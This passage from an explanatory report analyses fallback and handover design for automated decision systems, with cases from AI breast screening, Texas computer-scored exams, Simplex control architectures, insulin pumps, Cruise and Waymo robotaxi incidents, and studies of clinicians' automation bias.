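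In the NHS study, the first reader's sensitivity was only 43.7%, about half the figure in the German simulation. The NHS study followed women for 39 months and counted interval cancers, while the German data included only cancers that screening had found. Leaving out the cancers that everyone missed makes measured sensitivity much higher, so the gap does not necessarily mean the NHS readers were worse.

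A software update can change which route a case takes even if the threshold stays the same. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one on Norwegian scans. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, the share of these cancers going to a single reader would fall from 12.9% to 6.5%. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers.

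Simulations are still useful for rejecting a poor model or choosing which thresholds to try first. They are much weaker evidence of how many cancers a programme will find, because that also depends on how radiologists respond and what the new scans look like. The same caution applies to systems that learn from past data how to divide cases. CoDoC, which Dvijotham and colleagues proposed in 2023, is an example of learning to defer with a fixed model. It learns when to trust a diagnostic model's confidence score and when to ask a clinician.

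A related system grades liver scarring from CT scans. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* found that radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, while the model was better at early scarring. On test data, the system reduced the number of scans that needed a radiologist's assessment by between 73.7% and 92.0%. A hospital would still need a live trial to learn how the system affects patients.

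### Whether the doctor should see the model's opinion

A hospital could also give every case to a doctor along with the model's opinion, instead of dividing the cases between the two. This works only if the doctor knows when to follow the model. The liver study cites research showing that a model's result can bias radiologists, and that senior radiologists may put their own judgement first. The doctor's final answer could then be worse than the model's on some cases and worse than the doctor's unaided answer on others.

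The German researchers tried to limit this problem. In the simulated route, a referred scan reaches the radiologist without the model's classification. In PRAIM, the alert appears only after the radiologist has judged the scan to be clear. However, the radiologist sees the "normal" label before reading the scan. The median reading time was 16 seconds for scans with this label and 30 seconds for scans with neither a label nor an alert.

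The cancer counts raise some concern about the shorter reading times, which are fine if those scans are easy. Among scans that the model considered normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 (0.13 per 1,000) in the AI group and 25 in 107,164 (0.23 per 1,000) in the group without AI. The "normal" label may have led radiologists to miss a few cancers they would otherwise have caught. But the numbers are small, and the radiologists' choice of viewer could also explain the difference.

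If the label has this effect, having a radiologist read these scans is a weaker safeguard than it appears. A screening programme could test this by hiding the label on a random sample of them. If radiologists found cancer no more often in the sample than in the labelled scans, the case for leaving such scans unread would be stronger. If they found it more often, the programme should hide the label until the radiologist has made a first decision.

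### Exam answers in Texas

Texas has gone further than the breast screening programmes by letting software give most written answers in its state school tests, known as STAAR, their final score without a person reading them. The tests began to include many more written answers in 2023. Computer scoring saves $15–20 million a year and cut the number of temporary scorers from about 6,000 to fewer than 2,000, according to The Texas Tribune (2024).

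The software learns from answers that people have already scored. It scores every answer first, then sends at least a quarter to human scorers, whose score replaces its own, as the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) explains. People score all the tests taken in Spanish. The agency's technical report, *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, covers 9.69 million answers in reading and writing tests, of which 28.2% went to people. (The report also says that the software alone scored 72.2%, but the two figures add up to more than 100%.)

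| Reason for sending the answer to a person | Share of all answers |
|---|---|
| Random check | 9.6% |
| Unusual words, scores or patterns | 2.3% |
| Low confidence | 16.4% |

The low-confidence rule was meant to catch the 10% of answers with the lowest confidence. It caught more because the agency retrained the software during the test period and sent people the answers that either version had flagged. A percentile rule roughly fixes how much work goes to people, not the error rate. If the software scores one question badly, people will get about the same share of its answers as for a question the software scores well.

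The random check is the best part of the design because the human scorers don't see the software's score, so the agency can measure agreement independently. All 24 questions met the agency's standards on this sample. The software agreed with people much less often on low-confidence answers, as it should if the confidence signal is useful. It agreed with them very closely on answers flagged for unfamiliar vocabulary, so the agency is considering whether to stop sending those answers to people.

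The random check has a gap because some answers receive an automatic zero and never reach a person. These include essays of eight words or fewer, essays copied mostly from the exam paper, and answers written mainly in Spanish on the English test. The agency's 2023 description had implied that people would see answers flagged in this way. In the third grade, where pupils are about eight or nine, nearly 16% of essays received an automatic zero. The check covered 8.5% of that grade's essays, about what a 10% sample would produce if it left out the automatic zeros. The other grades show the same pattern. Most of these zeros may be correct, but the agency apparently can't confirm that from the sample it uses to defend its scoring.

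School districts began complaining soon after the software was first used in December 2023. The superintendent in Lewisville reported a "drastic increase" in zeros. The agency replied that a new marking scheme allowed zeros for poor answers as well as blank ones, and that most pupils who take the December test are retaking it after a low score. Either factor could raise the number of zeros even if the software worked correctly, but neither rules out a software fault.

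The dispute then moved to rescoring, in which a person marks the answer again. It costs $50, but the state waives the fee if the score rises. According to the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025), Dallas submitted 5,420 tests in 2025 and 35% received higher scores, down from about 43% the year before. At one Dallas high school, seven pupils went from failing their English test to passing. Across the state, the scores of about 28% of some 21,600 rescored tests had changed by late July.

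These percentages don't measure the software's error rate. People gave some of the original scores, districts choose tests they think deserve more points, and rescoring can't lower a score. Suppose a second scorer would give a higher mark to 15% of essays and a lower mark to another 15%, because people judge writing differently. Rescoring would then raise 15% of a random sample and lower none, even if the first scores were as good as the second. Districts that picked promising essays would see a higher percentage.

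The third-grade results are harder to dismiss. Of the roughly 450 third-grade tests that Dallas submitted for rescoring, about 85% received higher scores, and nearly 40% gained at least four points on a ten-point scale. Statewide, scores rose on about 70% of rescored third-grade tests. Ordinary differences between scorers could easily explain a one-point change, but they are less likely to explain a gain of four points or more. Third grade also had the highest share of automatic zeros the year before, although nobody has shown that these caused the later increases.

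In July 2025, a Texas court ruled for the state in a case brought by several districts. The court noted that rescoring shows whether the software and a person agreed, but not which of them was right. That is a fair criticism of the districts' figures, but it also applies to the agency's evidence, which measures agreement with human scorers. The agency could narrow the dispute by having experts rescore a random sample of tests, including automatic zeros and answers first scored by people, without seeing the original marks. If the experts' scores differed more from the software's than from the human scorers', the districts would have a much stronger case.

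## Falling back to fixed rules or a safe state

A breast scan or an exam essay can wait until a person is free to look at it. When a case can't wait, a fixed rule or a safe state may be the only fallback fast enough. A rule can also be the better choice when a person is available. If a heating system loses its weather forecast, holding the house at 19 degrees is good enough without anyone's input. A short rule also helps when engineers must prove in advance how a system will behave, because this is much harder to prove for a large model or a person.

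The rule acts without judgement, however. Its designers have to decide beforehand when it takes over, what it does and when it stops.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation Sha supervised, calls it a technique for combining two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

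Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a program that sorts a list. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program always sorts correctly but can't prove this for a faster one. They can still run the fast program inside a small verified wrapper, which lets it reorder items but not add, delete or change them. The wrapper also runs a timer and checks that the result is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list. Checking the order of 1,000 items takes 999 comparisons, while sorting them with a simple slow method can take almost 500,000.

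An office can use this design when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. For example, a model might plan the day's home visits for 40 caseworkers, and a few lines of code can check that no caseworker is booked in two places at once. If the plan fails the check, the office uses a simple timetable that is known to work.

Controlling a moving machine is harder because there may be no way to check whether a steering command is correct. Sha's solution is to check whether the system would still be recoverable after carrying out the command. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, set out a version that repeats these steps many times a second:

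1. The primary controller, which is capable but unverified, proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state the system would be in after that command.
3. The monitor checks whether the backup controller could keep the system safe from that state onwards.
4. If it could, the command goes through. If not, the backup controller takes over.

The system starts in a state from which the backup can keep it safe. A command goes through only if it leads to another such state, and once the backup takes over, it keeps the system in these states, so the system stays safe. This proof doesn't depend on the primary controller, so engineers can replace that controller without repeating the proof.

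A simple fallback component still depends on the rest of the system. Sha lists three properties that engineers must verify: faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple component, the simple component always runs on time, and it works correctly despite any of the faults that the design allows for.

The backup also limits what the primary controller may do. Boeing's 777 has a sophisticated primary flight controller and a simpler secondary one, which uses control laws developed for the 747. Sha explains that the primary controller should keep the aircraft within conditions that the secondary one can stabilise. A weaker backup therefore restricts the primary controller more, even if the backup never has to take over.

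### Why the switch must come early

Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and the backup controller can only brake, slowing the car at 5 metres per second squared. The stopping distance is v²/2a = 400/10 = 40 metres.

| Distance from the wall when braking starts | Speed on reaching the wall |
|---|---|
| 40 m | 0 km/h |
| 35 m | 25 km/h |
| 30 m | 36 km/h |
| 20 m | 51 km/h |
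| 10 m | 62 km/h |

A car 30 metres from a wall and going too fast to stop hasn't hit anything yet, but a crash is already inevitable. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states, which break no safety limit, from the smaller set of recoverable states, from which the backup can prevent the system from ever breaking one. The monitor has to switch to the backup before the system leaves the recoverable states.

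It also needs a margin for delay. If the monitor checks the distance every 0.1 seconds and the brakes take another 0.4 seconds to respond, the car can travel 10 metres before it starts to slow down, so the switch must come at 50 metres. If the primary controller could still be accelerating during that half second, the margin must be larger.

These figures assume a dry road. If rain halves the braking force, a monitor that switches at 50 metres lets the car hit the wall at 51 km/h. Designing for the worst road, by switching at 90 metres, would prevent this, but the backup would often interrupt needlessly in dry weather. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, try to avoid this choice for mobile robots. Their system calculates the safe region for the current conditions while it runs, and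 can choose between several backup controllers. It stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults.

The designers must also decide when the primary controller gets control back. Once the car has braked slightly, it needs less distance to stop, so the monitor could return control at once. The primary controller might then accelerate and trigger the brakes again. Hobbs and colleagues describe "latched" systems, which avoid this by keeping the backup in charge until a separate condition is met, such as that the car has stopped or a person has assessed the problem.

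People may also switch off a backup that takes over too often. The US Air Force's F-16 fighters have an automatic system that rolls the wings level and pulls up when the jet is about to hit the ground. In May 2016 it rescued a student who had passed out in a tight turn, after the jet lost more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds. But according to Hobbs and colleagues, one pilot said during development that a single false activation would probably make pilots turn the system off. The engineers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. They also had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. Based on the results, they set the system to act only when less than about 1.5 seconds remained.

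### Insulin pumps that lose their sensor

A car can fall back to stopping, but a person with type 1 diabetes needs insulin all the time. Too little can cause a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, and too much can cause unconsciousness. In a hybrid closed-loop system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose, and an algorithm adjusts the pump's background ("basal") insulin. It is called hybrid because the user still has to enter meals.

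When glucose readings are missing or doubtful, an insulin pump's algorithm has no sound basis for adjusting the dose. Medtronic's MiniMed system then switches to "Safe Basal", which delivers insulin at a fixed rate for a limited time. If usable readings don't return before the limit, the pump leaves automatic mode. It keeps delivering background insulin at preset rates, but the user has to check their glucose and make any corrections.

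The time limit matters because a small error in the fixed rate accumulates. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers someone's glucose by 2 mmol/L and the fixed rate is 0.2 units an hour too high. One hour of that excess would eventually lower glucose by 0.4 mmol/L, which is harmless for most people. Eight hours would lower it by 3.2 mmol/L, which could take a sleeping person from a normal 6 to a dangerous 2.8.

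In *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, a trial in adolescents and adults, participants spent more than 94% of their time in automatic mode. The system left that mode 1.2 times per person per week.

| Most common reasons for leaving automatic mode | Exits per person per week |
|---|---|
| The user switched it off | 0.3 |
| Safe Basal timed out without a sensor calibration | 0.3 |
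| Safe Basal timed out after the sensor expired | 0.2 |

The two kinds of Safe Basal timeout account for 0.5 of the 1.2 weekly exits, or about 42%. A warning before bedtime that a calibration is due or a sensor is about to expire could prevent some of these timeouts. This would help because about a quarter of all exits happened overnight, when the person taking over was probably asleep. There were no severe low-glucose episodes during the study phase.

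An earlier set of trials shows how a fallback can start at a bad moment. In *Unsupervised home use of an overnight closed‐loop system over 3–4 weeks*, two adults had severe low-glucose episodes about an hour after their systems lost the wireless connection to the pump. Before the connection failed, the algorithm had stopped their insulin because it predicted low glucose. A pump that returns to its usual rate at that point restarts insulin when the person least needs it. The trials don't prove that this caused the episodes. One person had been unusually active that day, and the other had probably received extra insulin by mistake while changing equipment. Still, a sensible default should keep insulin low for a while if glucose was falling at the last reliable reading.

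Outside such trials, people often use automatic mode less. *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes* followed 71 children who started on a hybrid system. Average time in automatic mode fell from 78% after four weeks to 63% after six months, and ten children eventually stopped using it. Sensor use fell by six percentage points over the same period, which can explain only part of the decline.

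*The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Type 1 Diabetes*, a review, reports that up to a third of users of one first-generation system stopped using its algorithm within three to six months. Their reasons included supply problems, frustration with the technology and more work than they expected. Newer systems may do better, but connections remain a weak point. In *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop*, a study of an open-source system, connectivity and communication problems made up 27% of all reported issues.

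A manufacturer that looks only at glucose levels in automatic mode will miss much of this. It should also count exits from that mode and the users who leave it for good, since each exit returns to the user a job the device was meant to do.

### The minimal risk condition

The equivalent of Safe Basal for an automated vehicle is the minimal risk condition. When the system can't continue a trip, for instance because a sensor has failed or the road is outside its approved area, it brings the vehicle to a stable stop. (Some cars ask a driver to take over first, and some robotaxis stop and wait for remote staff.)

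Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that SAE J3016, the engineering standard that defines a "minimal risk condition", requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Despite the name, the remaining risk need not be the lowest possible. It depends on where the vehicle stops and what it must do to get there.

| Situation | Risk of stopping in the lane | Risk of pulling over |
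|---|---|---|
| Sensor failure on a fast road | Another vehicle hits it from behind | It steers into something it can't detect |
| Lost connection on a quiet street | It blocks traffic | Low if the sensors work |
| Just after a collision | It blocks traffic | It runs over an injured person |

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable safety risk (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists a draft amendment from May that replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The new term is more accurate, since a vehicle can reduce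 one risk while creating another.

### The Cruise collision

On the night of 2 October 2023, a woman crossing a street in San Francisco stopped in the path of a human-driven Nissan. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of an empty robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Koopman reconstructed what happened next from two reports that Cruise had commissioned.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
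|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman |
| −0.8 | She enters the robotaxi's lane |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at about 30 km/h and classifies the collision as a side impact |
| 0.2 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with her underneath |
| 3.8 | Her body resists the movement and a front wheel spins |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see the car already moving |
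| 5.8 | The wheel slip triggers a gradual stop |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi comes to rest |

The car dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. Without the wheel slip, it might have continued for up to 30 metres.

Exponent, an engineering firm hired by Cruise, found that the car pulled over because it had misclassified the impact, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was if it had classified the impact correctly. It also reports that the car didn't recognise that it was already in the lane next to the kerb, where it had little to gain by pulling over.

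Exponent found no hardware or software that had stopped working. The car carried out its fallback of pulling over, which further injured a pedestrian who was already hurt. Pulling over depended on the car correctly identifying what it had hit, where it was and whether anyone was in the way, but its perception system had just lost track of the pedestrian, which made it risky to rely on. A camera showed her legs throughout, but the system never identified them as a person's. The car finally stopped when it detected wheel slip, a much cruder signal that worked because it didn't depend on recognising her.

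Koopman argues that the car should have waited for remote staff before moving. The timeline supports this, because the staff connected within five seconds and could see and hear that the car had hit someone. Even a short wait would have given them the information they needed, but they would also have needed the power to keep the car still.

A stationary car can also cause harm by blocking traffic or an ambulance. Cruise had faced heavy criticism for robotaxis that did this, and Koopman suggests that the criticism may have influenced the design. But a rule to stay put after a collision would apply to only a small share of stops, and a short wait in those cases would do little harm compared with driving over somebody.

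Koopman's evidence is limited because parts of Exponent's report are redacted and Cruise had an interest in what the reports concluded, but there is little doubt about the main sequence of events. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the incident. Cruise acknowledged that one reason was the state's claim that the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the incident.

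### When an office's model gives no answer

Administrative systems have defaults too, though perhaps nobody chose them deliberately. If the benefits office's model gives no decision, the software might approve the claim, reject it or hold it for a caseworker.

Suppose the model fails to decide 100 claims, of which 70 are valid. As before, a wrongful approval costs 200 units, a wrongful rejection 1,000 and a review 20. Suppose also that caseworkers make no mistakes and that each day of waiting does 10 units of harm to a claimant with a valid claim.

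| Default | Cost to the office | Cost to claimants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve all | 6,000 | 0 | 6,000 |
| Reject all | 0 | 70,000 | 70,000 |
| Hold for one day | 2,000 | 700 | 2,700 |
| Hold for ten days | 2,000 | 7,000 | 9,000 |

Holding the claims is cheapest if caseworkers can reach them within five days. If they take longer, approving all the claims is cheaper. Rejecting them is by far the worst choice overall, but it costs the office nothing unless people appeal, so an office that watches only its own budget could easily end up with that default.

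Approving by default can also harm claimants, because some will face an unexpected debt if the office later demands the money back. It invites abuse too, since someone who learns that unreadable documents lead to payment can send them deliberately. Limiting the amount paid and checking the claim later reduces both problems.

A hold works like a rejection for someone whose rent is due on Friday, even though it looks neutral. It therefore needs a time limit, as the pump's fixed rate does, and a second default for when the limit expires. For a new claim, that default could be a small provisional payment. For someone already receiving benefits, it could be last month's amount, paid until a caseworker has looked at the file.

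### How old rules go stale

The 777's secondary controller can use decades-old control laws because the physics of flight doesn't change. A fallback rule for benefit decisions must be updated when benefit rules change, which is easy to forget if the fallback rarely runs.

Suppose the office's backup rule rejects anyone earning more than 1,500 a month. The government raises the limit to 1,650, and the office retrains the model but forgets to update the backup. If one claimant in ten earns between the two amounts and would otherwise qualify, a backup that handles 20 claims a day will wrongly reject two of them, and hardly anyone will notice. If the model then fails for a whole day, the backup will handle all 1,000 claims and wrongly reject 100 people, at a cost of 100,000 units.

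Someone should therefore be responsible for each fallback rule, and the rule should have an expiry date after which it holds claims instead of deciding them. The office can also run the rule on claims that caseworkers have already settled and look for new disagreements with their decisions. Having the model and the rule read the income limit from the same table would prevent this mistake, but an error in that table would affect both.

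### Choosing a sound default

A default should need less evidence than the model it replaces. Designers can check this by listing everything the default depends on. An emergency stop needs working brakes, while Cruise's pull-over needed a correct account of the collision and the car's surroundings. At the benefits office, "pay the same as last month" needs one past record, but "reject anyone earning more than 1,650" needs the claimant's correct income, which may be the missing information.

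The fallback should also not fail for the same reason as the model. Suppose the model can't decide 2% of claims, and the fallback rule is wrong on 5% of ordinary claims. The office might expect one wrong decision from the fallback in every 1,000 claims. But if half of the undecided claims result from a broken income feed that also makes the rule wrong every time, the fallback will make between 10 and 11 wrong decisions per 1,000 claims on average. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the F-16 system guards against this kind of shared failure by not acting if a subsystem it relies on has failed, because with faulty navigation data it could roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. The office can look for shared failures by cutting off one data source at a time in a test system and checking what the fallback does.

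Finally, somebody should have measured the harm the default does when it runs. The pump trial did this by recording exits and medical emergencies. The Texas exam agency apparently did not do so for essays that automatically receive a zero, since its random checks seem to leave them out. The benefits office can apply its default to a few hundred old claims that caseworkers have checked carefully and count the wrongful approvals and rejections. For claims it holds, it should also call some of the claimants and ask how they managed during the wait, because the file will show only how long it lasted.

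## Handing a case to a person

A person who takes over a case has to work out what the case is about, what the model left undecided and what they are allowed to do. To do this, they need enough time, the relevant evidence, a clear reason for the handover, the authority to act and recent practice with similar cases. A full file with the message "low confidence, please review" gives them only the evidence, which they still have to find in the file.

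### Time to understand the problem

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected because the readings had become unreliable, and two co-pilots had to fly by hand at night over the Atlantic. One of them pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

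The speed readings were wrong for less than a minute, according to the 2012 final report by the BEA, the French accident investigator. The standard response is to hold a known pitch and engine power until the readings return, which takes little time if the crew know what has happened. But the displays did not clearly show that the computers had found conflicting speeds. The stall warning made things worse by stopping when the measured speed became very low and starting again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose.

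UN Regulation 157 sets a minimum handover time for cars that keep their lane automatically while the driver does something else. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car must keep driving for at least 10 seconds before it begins to stop, unless it has a severe fault. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, a car covers about 360 metres in that time.

In a 2017 study, Eriksson and Stanton measured how long 26 drivers took to resume control in a motorway simulator when nothing was urgent. The times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds, with a median of about 4.6 seconds for drivers who had been watching the road and 6.1 for those who had been reading. Ten seconds is therefore enough for most drivers but not all, although some of the slowest might have been quicker in an emergency. Even after resuming control, drivers in a 2014 simulator study by Merat and colleagues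 needed roughly 40 seconds to steady their steering.

Offices can make a similar mistake by measuring how quickly someone opens a file. If half of the benefits office's reviews take 12 minutes but one in ten takes 40, a quota based on 12 minutes will rush the caseworkers through the hardest claims.

### When the model withholds its answer

Simulations of a shared caseload, including the German one on breast screening, usually assume that people decide a referred case as they would without a model. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states.

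The clinicians read descriptions of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous breathing problem. Its three common causes are pneumonia, which is treated with antibiotics; heart failure, treated with diuretics; and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), treated with steroids. A patient can have any combination of the three, so each case required three separate decisions. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's records, and the researchers used their diagnoses as the correct answers.

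Each clinician saw nine of the 45 cases, the first three without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all of a model's predictions. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of some predictions. Before continuing, this group had to confirm that the tool "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" when it defers. Three of the last six cases included at least one prediction that the researchers had marked for withholding.

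They chose these predictions by looking at the correct diagnoses. From 135 predictions, they picked 28 on which the model was nearly always wrong. A real router makes mistakes, so they added some noise by including a few correct predictions, which made up about 11% of the 28. The other 107 stayed visible. (The paper says that the mechanism withheld every incorrect prediction, but it also gives the visible ones an average accuracy of 91%, which suggests that about ten of them were wrong.)

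The main results cover only decisions on the 28 selected predictions.

| Clinicians' treatment decisions | No AI | Wrong advice shown | Advice withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that they missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that they gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

The fall from 62% to 50% shows automation bias, since the clinicians did worse with wrong advice than with none. Withholding the advice removed almost all of the extra unneeded treatments, but missed treatments were as common as with the wrong advice. Clinicians still missed about 11 more of every 100 needed treatments than they had without AI. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may do these patients more harm than overtreatment.

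The rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy between 62% and 55% was not and may be due to chance. The five-point improvement over showing the wrong advice is also uncertain, because the researchers compared each AI group with the cases that had no AI, but didn't compare the two AI groups directly.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest two explanations for the missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken the model's deferral to mean that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had just confirmed that it didn't mean this. Or the predictions still on the screen may have drawn their attention. If the tool rates heart failure as likely and COPD as unlikely but defers on pneumonia, the clinician already has an explanation for the breathing problem and may stop looking for another.

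The effects differed between groups of clinicians:

- Wrong advice cut accuracy by 18 percentage points among 66 nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and by 10 points among 191 physicians. Withholding it recovered 13 of the 18 points but only 2 of the 10.
- Missed treatments rose by about the same amount in both of these groups when the model deferred (10 and 11 points).
- Among the 181 clinicians who had never used such a tool at work, missed treatments rose by 13 points when the model deferred. Among the 78 who had, they rose by 2.

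The last comparison suggests that people can learn what a deferral means, but the researchers did not test the subgroup differences for significance. The experienced users were also older and more likely to be physicians, and either difference could explain the result.

The study has other limits. Clinicians answered an online survey for a $50 gift card, with no real patient waiting and little training on the tool. They always saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness or practice could have affected the comparison with them. The researchers also used the correct diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. A hospital's router would not have those diagnoses, so it would hide more good advice and show more bad advice than the study's router did.

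### Why deferral helped in a simpler task

An earlier experiment had a better result. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras contained an animal. Each person judged 80 photographs on which the model had deferred, shown with one of four messages.

People were right 58.4% of the time when they saw no message. When they were told only that the model had deferred, accuracy rose to 61.9%, perhaps because they expected a hard photograph and looked more carefully. Showing the model's prediction lowered accuracy. The published averages imply that accuracy was about 59% when people saw both the prediction and the deferral, and between 56% and 57% when they saw only the prediction.

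Showing people only the model's prediction lowered their accuracy overall, even though the prediction was right for half of the photographs. Accuracy rose by 5.1 points when the prediction was right but fell by 8.7 points when it was wrong. People already tended to be right about the photographs the model got right, so correct predictions added little. They also followed the model more often when they were unsure. Because people are usually unsure about deferred cases, it is a bad idea to show them the model's best guess on those cases.

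The two studies' results probably differ because of how much model output people could still see after a deferral. Each photograph required one answer, so a deferral left no model prediction to look at. In the hospital cases, clinicians had to fill in one missing prediction while two others remained visible. The studies also differ in other ways, including their participants, and Bondi and colleagues doubt that their result would hold for other tasks or levels of expertise.

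A benefits claim resembles the hospital cases because it contains several questions, such as whether the job has ended, who lives in the household and how much they have saved. If the model defers on one question, the office should tell the caseworker that it deferred but hide its guess. The office should also hide the model's answers to the other questions until the caseworker has answered that one. Neither study tested this arrangement, so the office should try it on old claims first. It should count wrongful rejections separately from wrongful approvals, because overall accuracy would have hidden most of the problem Jabbour and colleagues found.

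### The school bus in Austin

In some handovers, the person only has to answer yes or no. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi stopped for a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. The bus was facing the other way, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out, and Texas law requires drivers in both directions to wait. The robotaxi sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the robotaxi drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

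This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report published in March by the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator. The report gives no probable cause, so the headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the findings, although the article itself says that the investigation is continuing. When the investigation opened in January, CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported that it could take 12 to 14 months.

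The robotaxi acted correctly at first, but apparently stopped doing so because of one wrong answer. Nobody was hurt, and five other vehicles passed the same bus.

The agent may have had enough evidence to answer correctly. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), agents can watch live video from the car's outside cameras, see a 3D picture of what its software has detected and rewind the recording. The preliminary account does not say what this agent looked at.

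The question was poor because it combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. "No" could mean that the vehicle was some other kind of bus or that the lights were off, and an agent who couldn't see the lights might also have chosen it. It would be better to ask about the lights and the stop arms separately and to offer "can't tell" as an answer. The car should go only after a positive statement, such as "the stop arms are folded and the red lights are off", so that a hasty or confused reply leaves it stopped. The answer should also expire after a few seconds, because a bus can switch on its signals while the agent is typing.

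Waymo maintains that its agents do not control the cars, and its *Advice, not control* (2026) describes their answers as advice that the driving system can use or reject. The principle is sensible, but its value depends on when the system rejects the advice. Here the car had enough evidence of a school bus to stop and ask, and the stop arms were still out after the agent replied.

There are good reasons to let one human agent's answer release a stopped car. The software refers the case to the agent because its confidence is low, and consulting the agent is useless if the answer has no effect. A car that waits for a second opinion also blocks the road, possibly in front of an ambulance.

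The value of a second check depends on how often agents make mistakes and how often two agents would make the same one. Suppose cars send agents queries about 1,000 school buses with active signals each month, and agents wrongly answer "No" for one in 200. If one answer is enough to release a car, the system wrongly releases five cars a month. If it needs the same answer from two agents whose errors are unrelated, it wrongly releases about one car every 40 months. But if half of the errors come from something that would mislead both agents, such as glare hiding the lights, it still wrongly releases two or three cars a month. A different kind of evidence, such as the car's own detection of the stop arm, would then help more than a second agent watching the same video.

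One agent's answer should be enough to keep a car stopped, but not to release it while its own sensors still indicate a school bus with active signals. Waiting does little harm here, because the bus will usually drive off within a minute or two. If it doesn't, the car can ask a second agent. The EU AI Act's two-person rule for remote biometric identification follows similar reasoning.

Software can also release a stop too easily, without a human answer. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo cars that had stopped for school buses set off again because their software classified them as possibly in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to this fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) and finished installing a fix by 17 November. In the January case, the car sent a question to a person and then set off, so the fix may not have covered it.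 NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, has since opened an inquiry into whether the recall worked, and Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after the fix.

### Authority to decide

The person's authority should match what they can know and what they have trained for. Waymo divides this authority by task. Ordinary agents respond to queries sent by the cars, while a separate US team with additional certification deals with emergency services and the aftermath of collisions.

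A review can become a formality if the reviewer has too little authority. Suppose a caseworker at the benefits office can accept the model's suggestion with one click but needs a written explanation and a manager's signature to overrule it. If accepting takes five minutes and overruling takes 25, a caseworker with a full queue has a strong reason to agree. The office should require the same explanation for both choices. It should also let caseworkers phone the claimant, ask for a document and make a small provisional payment without permission. Otherwise, a caseworker without enough evidence can do little except guess or leave the claim in the queue.

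### Keeping people in practice

Air France's co-pilots had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed, according to the BEA. The autopilot normally flew the plane at that altitude, so they had little chance to learn on the job.

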